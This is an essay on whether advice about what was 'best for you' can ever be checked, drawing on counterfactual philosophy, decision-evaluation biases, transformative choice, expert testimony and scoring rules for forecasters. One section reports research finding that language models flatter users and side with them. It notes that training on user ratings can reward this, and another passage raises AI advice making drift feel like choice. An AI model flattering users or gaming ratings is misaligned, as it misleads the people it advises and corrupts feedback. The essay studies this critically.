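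Sarvet and Stensrud also argue that if a policy aims to avoid harm in this sense, nobody can find out afterwards whether it succeeded, because patients never learn which type they were. They add that, in general, more people will die under such a policy than under one that minimises deaths. A recipient may still care about this kind of harm, but an adviser who claims to have avoided it is making another claim that nobody can check directly.

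### Is there a fact about the other life?

The four types of worker, and the tables that gave each option a single score, depend on there being a definite answer to what would have happened at the other employer. Dawid and Senn object that such fixed potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe determines everything that follows, and that even then it is hard to allow for events after the treatment. In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's use of counterfactuals in personalised medicine "utterly meaningless".

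Philosophers have studied the same question through sentences such as "if the worker had changed employer, they would have averaged more than 7.1". Under the account Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968, this sentence is true if the worker averages more than 7.1 in the possible world most like ours among those where they change employer. David Lewis objected in 1973 that there may be no single most similar world. For example, the worker may join a firm with a wonderful manager in one world, while in another, equally similar to ours, the manager leaves after a month.

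On Lewis's theory, the sentence is true only if the worker averages more than 7.1 in all the closest worlds (leaving aside cases where worlds get closer and closer without limit). If the worker does so in only some of them, the sentence is false, but so is "they would have averaged 7.1 or less". It is then false both that retraining was at least as good as changing employer and that changing employer would have been better. Stalnaker later said that in such ties the sentence is neither true nor false, so the adviser's claim is not true on either theory.

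Alan Hájek takes this further in his manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. Suppose someone had let go of a plate. Physics allows a minute chance that it would have flown sideways, so it might not have fallen. Hájek argues that it is therefore not true that it would have fallen. The same reasoning makes nearly every ordinary "would" sentence false. He thinks people can usually say something true instead, such as "it would very probably have fallen".

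David Lewis, however, held that a world with such a freakish event is less like ours, so it can be ignored. Karen Lewis argues that people in ordinary conversation properly disregard remote possibilities, and that the plate sentence is true in that context. These arguments may work for the plate sentence, but they do little to support the claim about the office worker. Ordinary events such as a manager leaving, a merger or a quarrel with a colleague could each move a ten-year average by more than 0.3 points.

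Others reject Hájek's step from "might not" to "not true that it would". They think "it might not have fallen" can mean only that the speaker can't rule it out, so there may be a fact about the worker's other life that nobody can know. A determinist can say something similar, but would first have to specify the change precisely. "Changing employer" covers many firms and starting dates, and physical law can fix an outcome for each without making any of them *the* outcome of changing employer.

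Options can also be compared for one person without assuming that each has a fixed outcome. Gelman and Mikhaeil's players each have a probability of survival under each gun, even if there is no fact about which chamber would have come up. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a related compromise between Pearl and Dawid, an account of counterfactuals that does not assume determinism. For the worker, each option would have a probability for each possible ten-year average. These probabilities, given everything about the worker and the world on the day of the advice, are enough for the before-the-fact reading.

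Nobody has all that information, but the claim is still meaningful with less. "Given that you have cared for a sick relative, and given what we know about nursing and office work, retraining has the highest expected value" can be true even if there is no fact about how the worker's life would have gone otherwise. It depends on the average outcome under each option, not on b and h. Trials can provide evidence about those averages, but the adviser still has to justify the choice of group and explain why its results apply to this worker.

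The after-the-fact reading is true or false in some cases. For example, an option that would have killed the worker however events unfolded was worse than a decade at 7.1. But when the alternatives could plausibly have turned out above or below 7.1, as with most careers, "retraining was in fact best for you" may be neither true nor false. If it is one or the other, which one depends on an outcome that nobody will ever observe.

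## Why the recipient's later verdict is weak evidence

The careers service could check the advice by asking the office worker at 44 whether retraining was the best thing to do, but the answer would be weak evidence. A "yes" would sound like confirmation because the worker has by then finished training, spent years on the wards, and come to know this life better than any adviser or statistician.

How much a yes proves depends on how often people also say yes when the advice was wrong. Suppose a checker begins by thinking it equally likely that retraining was or was not best. Suppose too that 85% of the workers for whom it was best later say yes, and so do 75% of the workers who would have done better elsewhere. After hearing a yes, the checker should put the probability that the advice was right at

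(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.53,

which is barely higher than before. If only 20% of the wrongly advised workers said yes, the answer would be 0.81. These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect many wrongly advised people to say yes. They have seen only one outcome, they tend to favour whatever they chose, and the choice may have changed what they want from life.

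### Judging the advice by how things went

A recipient who has seen one outcome will probably judge the advice by it, even if the outcome was luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain and has had to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

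The doctor had the same information in both versions, and the students knew all of it. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. The true bias may be larger, because each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Four thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias in their ratings.

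Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The outcome mattered more when the doctor had made the decision than when the patient had:

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
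| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Unlike the students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and even they gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96).

One of the original experiments comes close to a case of advice. Baron and Hershey told 29 people that the patient could not decide and had asked the doctor, whose recommendation the patient would follow. Someone else would carry out the treatment, so a bad result could not reflect the doctor's surgical skill. The researchers used ratings only from people who said that outcomes should not affect how they rated the decisions. Good outcomes still raised the ratings by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, which is a small effect, but one that these people were trying to avoid.

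It is sometimes reasonable to judge advice by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and the office worker usually doesn't know what the adviser knew. If the hospital turns out to be chronically short of staff, the worker may reasonably wonder whether the adviser looked into it. But the worker can ask what the adviser knew, and once that is clear, the unhappy decade is no further evidence of whether the advice was sensible when given.

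All this concerns the before-the-fact reading. On the after-the-fact reading, outcomes are exactly what matters, but the judge needs the outcomes of the other options as well. Another of the 1988 experiments shows that people do use those outcomes when they can see them. Forty people read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and who would learn how the gamble came out whichever he took. They again rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30:

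| He chose | He got | The other option gave | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | $300 | $200 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | $0 | $200 | −6.5 |
| The $200 | $200 | $300 | 9.3 |
| The $200 | $200 | $0 | 15.1 |

In the last two rows, the man makes the same choice and receives the same money, but people thought better of him when the gamble he rejected would have lost. This is a mistake as a judgement of his thinking, since he could not have known the outcome, but comparing what he received with what the gamble would have paid is the right way to judge whether he took the better option. Baron and Hershey note that they could not have run this test with medical cases, where the outcome of the rejected option is usually unknown.

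A worker also can't see how the other job would have gone, so they have to guess, and the guess is open to a further bias.

### Liking and remembering what one chose

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let each choose one of two items as a gift, and then asked them to rate the items again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists call this "spreading" and have repeated the experiment many times. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people reduce by deciding that it was not so good.

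If the same thing happens with careers, the worker will come to think better of nursing and worse of the other employer. Daily experience may correct the first opinion, but nothing corrects the second, because the worker never goes to the other employer.

For half a century, few people questioned what Brehm's design measures. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. This can happen because ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what the person already liked.

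A small example shows how this works. Suppose a woman rates both the toaster and the lamp 6. Suppose too that every rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability, and that true likings of 5 and 7 are equally common. There are then four equally likely possibilities for how much she really likes the two items. She picks the one she likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally:

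| True liking of toaster | True liking of lamp | Liking of chosen item | Liking of rejected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If she rates the items again with fresh errors, the chosen item will average 6.5 and the rejected one 5.5. She first rated both 6, so a researcher would report one point of spreading, although she likes each item as much as before.

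Chen and Risen presented their argument as a general mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the proof is wrong as stated, though it can be repaired for a particular case. So the error Chen and Risen described can produce spreading, as in the example, but need not account for all of it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point to experiments on "blind" choice, in which people choose without knowing which item is which. Spreading still appears in these experiments, even though such a choice cannot reveal an existing preference.

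Other researchers correct the design by adding a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. Any spreading in that group must come from imprecise ratings, because its members have not chosen yet, and the researchers can subtract it. Still others mislead people about which of two options they picked, and find that later choices move towards the option people believe they picked.

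In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled the studies that avoid the error and reached the conclusion in their title. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that had participants explicitly compare the items and found no evidence that choosing had changed their preferences. On balance, choosing probably changes people's preferences somewhat, but less than the early experiments suggested.

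Most of this evidence comes from short experiments with minor items, so it gives no estimate for a career. The pressure to justify a career might be much greater, since the worker has put years of income and effort into it. But ten years of night shifts also give the worker plenty of evidence against wishful thinking. In the worker's first world, though, the two jobs differed by only 0.3 points, so a slight fondness for the chosen life would be enough to hide the difference.

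If choosing nursing makes the worker enjoy nursing more, that enjoyment is real and should count in favour of retraining. But committing to another employer might have made the worker enjoy that job more too. The worker experiences only the first effect, so they count only that one, when a fair comparison would include both.

Memory also favours the chosen option. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, people chose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. Later they saw the features again and had to say which option each had belonged to. When they made mistakes, they tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the one they had rejected. A nurse with the same tendency might recall that the other firm had the long commute, when the hospital did.

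The bias seems to depend on what people believe about the choice. In later work, the same three psychologists found no such bias when an experimenter had assigned the options. When Linda Henkel and Mather misled people about which option they had chosen, people's memories favoured the one they believed they had picked. Someone who follows advice may or may not see the choice as their own. A worker who thinks "I decided to become a nurse" may remember the alternatives less fairly than one who thinks "they sent me to nursing school". These experiments did not involve a trusted adviser, so this is a guess.

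### When the person who judges has changed

Even if the worker has a perfect memory and no need to justify anything, their verdict at 44 may still be weak evidence, because they may want different things than they did when they asked for advice at 34.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed such choices in a 2006 essay on big decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises her account of these decisions as ones that transform the person, cannot be revoked, and leave the person in the shadow of the life not taken. Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become a bore, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became the same sort of bore, and was happy. His happiness is real, but it doesn't show that his earlier self was wrong, because becoming happy in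 that way was just what he had wanted to avoid.

L. A. Paul developed the best-known argument about such cases in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. It can be set out in four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person compares the expected values of the options.
2. When the value of an outcome lies in what it is like to live it, the person must know what it is like in order to value it.
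3. Some experiences are *epistemically transformative*, which means that nobody can know what they are like without having had them.
4. Some are also *personally transformative*, which means that they change what the person values, so there are two sets of values and no obvious way to choose between them.

So people cannot make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining each future and asking how good it would be for them. Paul's main example is having a first child. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

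Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, extends the argument to advice from AI. He argues that even an ideal system, which draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, could not enable someone to make a transformative choice rationally, because it would lack data on how much that person would value the outcome. It could estimate the worker's chance of passing the nursing course, but not how much the worker would value being a nurse.

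For many careers, the premises don't seem to support a conclusion this strong. Premise 2 has exceptions, as Paul recognises. For example, people can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without experiencing it. Premise 3 is a matter of degree. The worker nursed a dying father, so they know part of what nursing is like, and they could learn more by shadowing a nurse for a week.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a person who doesn't know how much they would value something can treat that as one more uncertainty. If the worker thinks there is a 70% chance that they would rate a nurse's life at 8 and a 30% chance that they would rate it at 4, its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The worker can base those probabilities on what nurses report. Paul doubts that such reports are enough, partly because the nurses may differ from the worker in ways that matter. Choosing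 a comparison group is a serious but familiar problem, and the worker can still make an estimate, though an uncertain one.

By age 44, the worker knows what nursing is like, so premise 3 no longer keeps them from judging that half of the comparison. They still don't know what ten years at the other employer would have been like. But premise 4 is now a bigger problem than it was at 34, because their values may already have changed.

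The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose just two things matter to the worker, being comfortable (money, sleep, free weekends) and being useful to others. Retraining leads to a life that scores 5 for comfort and 9 for usefulness. Changing employer leads to one that scores 8 for comfort and 5 for usefulness. At 34 the worker gives comfort a weight of 60% and usefulness 40%, so retraining is worth

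0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6,

and changing employer is worth 6.8. Nursing would teach the worker to care more about usefulness, shifting the weights to 30% and 70%. Ten comfortable years in an office would shift them the other way, to 70% and 30%. The same two lives then receive these scores:

| Who is judging | Retrain | Change employer |
|---|---|---|
| The worker at 34 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| The worker at 44, after nursing | 7.8 | 5.9 |
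| The worker at 44, after changing employer | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The worker who retrained as a nurse is sure that retraining was best. If they had changed employer instead, they would be just as sure that changing employer was best. These two versions of the worker disagree because each applies the standard they learned from the life they lived, even though both know every fact about both lives and neither is fooling themselves.

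Comparing how satisfied the worker would be in each life judges each life by the values it produces. The nurse would rate nursing at 7.8, and the office worker would rate office work at 7.1, so retraining scores higher. But by the values the worker held when they asked for advice, retraining scores 0.2 lower than office work. Using average life satisfaction as the measure of "best", as the worker's example does, therefore assumes that each life should be judged by the values it produces. It also assumes that a nurse and an office worker mean the same thing by a point on the scale.

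Pettigrew offers a way to include both judges. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that a person should value each option by a weighted average of the values that their past, present and future selves would place on it. For simplicity, leave out past selves and give the worker at 34 a weight of w and the worker at 44 the rest. Each option then brings its own future self into the calculation:

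retraining: 6.6w + 7.8(1 − w),

changing employer: 6.8w + 7.1(1 − w).

Retraining scores higher than changing employer if 0.7(1 − w) is greater than 0.2w, where w is the weight given to the present self. This holds when w is less than about 0.78. If the two selves count equally, retraining scores 7.2 and changing employer scores 6.95. If the present self gets 90% of the weight, changing employer scores higher.

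On this view the later verdict is one term in the average, but it cannot settle the question alone because it leaves out the earlier self and the future self on the path not taken. Someone also has to set w. Pettigrew leaves people some freedom here, and two reasonable people might choose 0.5 and 0.9. An adviser who says "it is best for you" has therefore made an unstated choice about which "you" they mean. That choice could be reasonable, but the worker's contentment at 44 does not show that the adviser chose well.

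Not every career change alters people this much. If the weights had moved only from 60% to 55%, the worker at 34 and the nurse at 44 would still disagree about these two jobs, but only because the options were so close. If one option is better by the old standard and every new one, changing values do not undermine the verdict.

### When the adviser shapes the verdict

In the table, the job changes the worker's values, but an adviser can change them too. Suppose the careers adviser phones every few months, praises the worker's progress, and sends articles about how meaningful nursing is. By 44 the worker sees life largely as the adviser does and reports that the advice was excellent. This report seems to confirm the adviser's claim, but the adviser helped shape the values the worker used to judge it.

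Villiger describes a version of this problem, raised by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in software that predicts preferences. Such a program can become more accurate by learning what people like or by getting them to like what it predicted. Villiger imagines someone who only moderately enjoys a film that Netflix recommended. The program could update its prediction, or it could keep recommending similar films. People tend to grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly (the mere exposure effect), so the viewer may come to like them. The prediction would then be correct, though it was wrong when first made. Villiger does not claim that Netflix does this.

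A simple test is to ask whether the same phone calls and articles, used to recommend office work, could have produced a contented office worker. If so, the nurse's contentment is evidence of the adviser's influence and almost no evidence about which job was better. In the earlier calculation, the two percentages are then equal, and a yes leaves the probability at 50%. If the adviser's encouragement could only have worked for nursing, because something in the worker responded to nursing, the contentment is stronger evidence that nursing was the better job.

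Influence of this kind is not always objectionable. Teachers change what their pupils enjoy, and an adviser may give the worker good reasons to care more about being useful. A worker who can state those reasons and still accepts them has a better claim to the new standard than one who absorbed it through repetition. But even a well-founded new standard came after the advice, so a verdict based on it cannot show that the advice was best by the standard the worker had when they received it.

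A recommendation can become true without any change in the adviser's behaviour. Villiger discusses "hard choices", in which two options are *on a par*: neither is better, but they are not exactly equal. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If two jobs were exactly equal, a pay rise of £100 a year would make one of them better, but someone torn between nursing and office work would probably still be torn. If retraining and changing employer are on a par, it is false that retraining is at least as good as changing employer, and the reverse is also false.

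Villiger takes up the view that a person can create a new reason in favour of an option by committing to it. He suggests that AI could help by supporting the person through this process. On this view, the worker who commits to nursing gains a reason to prefer it that did not exist when they received the advice. At 44 they may truthfully say that nursing is best for them, even though the adviser's claim was false when they received it.

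The worker's sense of having chosen also doesn't show how the choice came about. Ji uses Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life, being converted to it by a force that overrides one's own judgement, and drifting into it. People can end up happy in a life they drifted into and miserable in one they opted for, so happiness does not show which of these happened. Ji argues that AI advice can make drifting look like opting. A system that ranks careers and presents one as the realistic path may leave the worker feeling that they decided, even though they never examined the ranking. Ji does not measure how common this is.

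*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides more direct evidence that an adviser can win good ratings just by agreeing. The researchers first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

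The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a version that approved of what they had done, and others got one that disapproved.

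Approval changed how participants saw both the adviser and the dispute. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments with comparable percentages, they trusted the approving adviser 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had sided with them felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make changes.

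People did not seem to notice the flattery. They often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they used such words about as often for the disapproving one, according to an earlier preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One reason may be the style of the replies. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a desire to understand the relationship. It never told him he was right, but he could easily have taken the reply for an impartial assessment.

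Human advisers can probably win approval in the same way. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, software wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. People rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but approval swayed their judgement of the dispute to a similar degree whether they believed the reply came from a person or from software.

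Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in their study, which compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral adviser. According to the preprint, the disapproving chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have marked it down for being harsh, and they might have rated a balanced adviser as highly as the approving one. The researchers found a neutral control hard to create because participants often read neutral replies as approving. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the 49% may not describe current ones.

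Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, before apologising or refusing to apologise could have had consequences. The experiments therefore do not show that the approving advice turned out worse for anyone. In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been in the right. The ratings do show that people's opinion of an adviser can rise for a reason unconnected with how the advice works out. Similarly, in the UK trial of chatbot advice, people who had followed suggestions about hobbies rated them a few weeks later as highly as others rated the personal advice they had followed.

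This matters more if the adviser learns from the ratings. Developers train many language models partly on which replies users prefer. In a letter to Science that Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls flattery "a predictable by-product" of such training. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, concedes that no single human standard is a perfect comparison, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. People can therefore dispute how much approval is too much. But if training rewards whatever earns good ratings, the adviser will tend to learn ways of earning them that are unrelated to the recipient's interests, and a good rating will then be weaker evidence of good advice than it was before the training.

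## Scoring an adviser when only the chosen option's outcome is seen

If the worker's opinion at 44 is such weak evidence about the advice, the worker could check the adviser instead. An adviser makes recommendations to many people over many years. Even if nobody can confirm that a particular recommendation was best for the person who received it, the adviser's qualifications, motives and past forecasts may show how far to trust the next one.

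### Choosing between experts

Suppose one careers adviser tells the office worker to retrain and another tells them to change employer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who doesn't know enough to settle a question directly can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by qualified people, the experts' interests, and their track records.

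The trouble with arguments is that many of their premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. The worker can check how far away the hospital is, but not whether people who qualify as nurses in their late thirties tend to stay. The worker can still notice that one adviser answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not proof. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them through coaching. And a debate between these two advisers will probably cover only the two options they recommend. (Testing the reasons themselves is the subject of the next section.)

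Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an adviser says "retrain" to 80% of the people for whom retraining is best and to 20% of the people for whom it isn't. If a worker starts at even odds that retraining is best, the recommendation multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and raises the probability to 80%. If an equally good adviser independently says the same, the probability rises to 94%. If the second adviser just repeats whatever the first believes, it stays at 80%. Goldman proves that a follower who agrees with the first adviser only 80% or 40% of the time also fails to raise the probability, as long as the follower is no less likely to agree when the first adviser is wrong. Careers advisers who took the same course and read the same report on the job market may be less independent than they seem.

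An adviser who expects the worker to get a second opinion may also adjust their own advice to account for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the recipient's AI assistant will say, perhaps by asking the same assistant. Suppose the worker averages three estimates of how satisfying nursing would be: their own guess of 7, the assistant's 6 and the adviser's. An adviser who wants the worker to end up at 7 should say 8. The adviser may mean well, and in the paper's experiment with 69 people, a simple version of this adjustment made participants' final forecasts more accurate on average. But an adviser who merely wants to fill a nursing course can use the same method, and the worker can't tell how much the adviser and the assistant really disagree.

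Credentials show that other experts accept the adviser's training, so they are no more reliable than those experts' judgement. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found practitioners' expertise scientifically doubtful despite their many credentials. Even a good diploma in careers guidance shows only that the adviser knows about jobs, not that they know this worker.

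Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman reports a study of published cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. It is still sensible to ask whether the nursing college pays the adviser for each recruit. Even if it doesn't, the adviser may have a bias that the whole profession shares, and Goldman thinks novices will find that kind especially hard to detect.

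Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked.

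"Retraining was best for you" can never be checked in this way, because nobody sees how the other options would have gone. Goldman's account of repairs includes the condition that the treated system recovers faster than untreated ones, so the novice needs untreated ones for comparison. An adviser with 90% contented clients may just attract cheerful people, while one with 60% may take on people with poor prospects and find the best option for each. Randomly assigning clients to the two advisers would make their clients comparable, but both advisers could still be missing the best options.

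*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues that novices have little hope of settling expert disputes themselves, and that philosophers should give up on the problem of how novices can choose between experts.

### When the buyer cannot tell even afterwards

In a 1973 paper, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described "credence" qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. Economists call goods and services with such qualities *credence goods*. The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A dentist who fills a healthy tooth leaves the patient with a tooth that doesn't hurt, just like a dentist who fills a decayed one. The patient with the unnecessary filling may still recommend the dentist to friends.

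In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that some of them were looking for work rather than making honest mistakes.

The researchers could count the bad recommendations because they knew that the patient's teeth needed nothing. Nobody knows which option is best for the office worker, so a careers service could not run the same test with a fake client. Even the advisers may not know, since they have no equivalent of a dentist's X-ray and must forecast how two different lives would go over ten years.

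### Calibration and the Brier score

Since the adviser is forecasting, the service could ask for probabilities and score them. As before, a decade counts as good if the worker's satisfaction averages at least 7. An adviser is *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose half of an adviser's clients have a 90% chance of a good decade and the other half have a 50% chance. An adviser who can't tell them apart and says "70%" to everyone is perfectly calibrated.

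The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also rewards telling clients apart. If the adviser says p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the decade is good and p² when it isn't. An adviser who believes the true chance is q therefore expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from luck, and the adviser cannot reduce it by changing the forecast. The term (p − q)² is the extra penalty for saying p while believing q, and it is zero only when p = q. So the adviser gets the lowest expected penalty by saying what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called "strictly proper". In the example, the adviser who says 70% to everyone has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who correctly says 90% to half the clients and 50% to the rest averages 0.17.

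### The forecast that nobody scores

To choose between options, the worker needs a forecast for each. Suppose the adviser believes that changing employer has an 80% chance of leading to a good decade and retraining a 70% chance. The nursing college pays for recruits, so the adviser reports 40% for changing employer and an honest 70% for retraining.

The worker retrains. Ten years later, the service scores the 70% forecast, for which the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It can't score the 40% forecast, because the worker never changed employer. Saying 10% or 60% instead of 40% would have had the same result, so the lie doesn't increase the adviser's penalty, however large it is. If the adviser does this to a hundred similar workers, about 70 will have good decades and the adviser will look perfectly calibrated, even though about 80 would have had good decades if the adviser had told the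 truth.

If the adviser had been honest, the worker would have changed employer, and the service would have scored the 80% forecast instead. The expected penalty on that forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In this case the adviser would have scored slightly better by being honest, but only because an 80% chance is easier to predict than a 70% chance.

With other numbers, the same effect rewards steering people towards bad options. Suppose changing employer has a 50% chance of success and retraining has none. The honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.25. An adviser who claims that changing employer is hopeless too, and ranks it just below retraining, can send the worker to nursing school with a forecast of 0% and receive no penalty. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a similar example, in which an expert paid by the Brier score prefers an option that is certain to turn out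 badly to a better one with an uncertain outcome.

### Taking the other option one time in ten

One fix is to give every forecast some chance of being tested. Using a ten-sided die, the worker takes the option with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other option with probability 0.1. The service then divides the penalty by the probability of the option the worker took, so a penalty on the less likely option is multiplied by ten.

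If the adviser says 40% for changing employer and believes 80%, the ordinary Brier penalty on that forecast would average

0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.32,

compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast. The worker changes employer only one time in ten, but the penalty is then ten times as large, so the adviser again expects 0.1 × 10 × 0.32 = 0.32. The extra penalty for lying is back to 0.32 − 0.16 = (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16.

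| Forecasts for changing employer and retraining | Option taken nine times in ten | Expected penalty, changing employer | Expected penalty, retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% (honest) | Changing employer | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 40% and 70% | Retraining | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The adviser also no longer gains by steering the worker towards an option whose outcome is easy to predict, because each forecast adds the same amount to the expected total score whichever option the worker is likely to choose.

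*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this problem to that of a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant tends to pick, they will neglect the others. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to the marks on rarely chosen questions, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

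The repair requires somebody to sometimes take the option that looks worse. With honest forecasts, the worker would end up retraining one time in ten, and their overall chance of a good decade would fall from 80% to 79%. The average loss is small, but a worker whom chance assigns to retraining ends up with a different career. The rule also applies to every option on the list, so in the case of the physician with three drugs, it would sometimes give the patient a drug that the physician believed was fatal.

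Making the unlikely option rarer reduces this loss, and Chen and colleagues show that the probability of taking the preferred option can be arbitrarily close to 1. But the penalties grow in proportion. If the worker changes employer one time in a thousand and it goes well, the penalty for having said 40% is 360 instead of 0.36. The calculation assumes that the adviser cares only about the average penalty and could pay such a large one. It also assumes that the worker follows the die. Someone who has just heard that an option is worse has good reason to ignore the die, and an adviser who expects this can lie as safely as before.

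### Decision markets

The same problem affects groups of advisers. In a prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns money according to how much their revision improved it. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, with a separate prediction market for each option. The decision-maker would choose the option with the best predicted outcome and cancel all bets on the others.

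Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward dishonesty. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader accepts the forecast for wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

If this trader corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind. The bets on solar are then cancelled, and the trader expects to earn nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. The trader does better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction under the scoring rule that Chen and colleagues use. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of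 profit when it could have had 2/5.

According to Chen and colleagues, random choice is the only way for such a market to guarantee honest forecasts about every option. For example, two traders might agree about everything except wind, which one gives an 80% chance of profit and the other 20%. If the company is certain not to choose wind, any given set of forecasts will earn both traders the same on average. The same forecasts are then best for both, and they can't be honest for both because the traders disagree about wind. The company doesn't have to announce its probabilities in advance, as long as the traders believe that every option has a chance of being chosen and that the payments will reflect that chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) likewise notes that always taking the top-rated option can fail to reward truthful forecasts, whatever the scoring rule.

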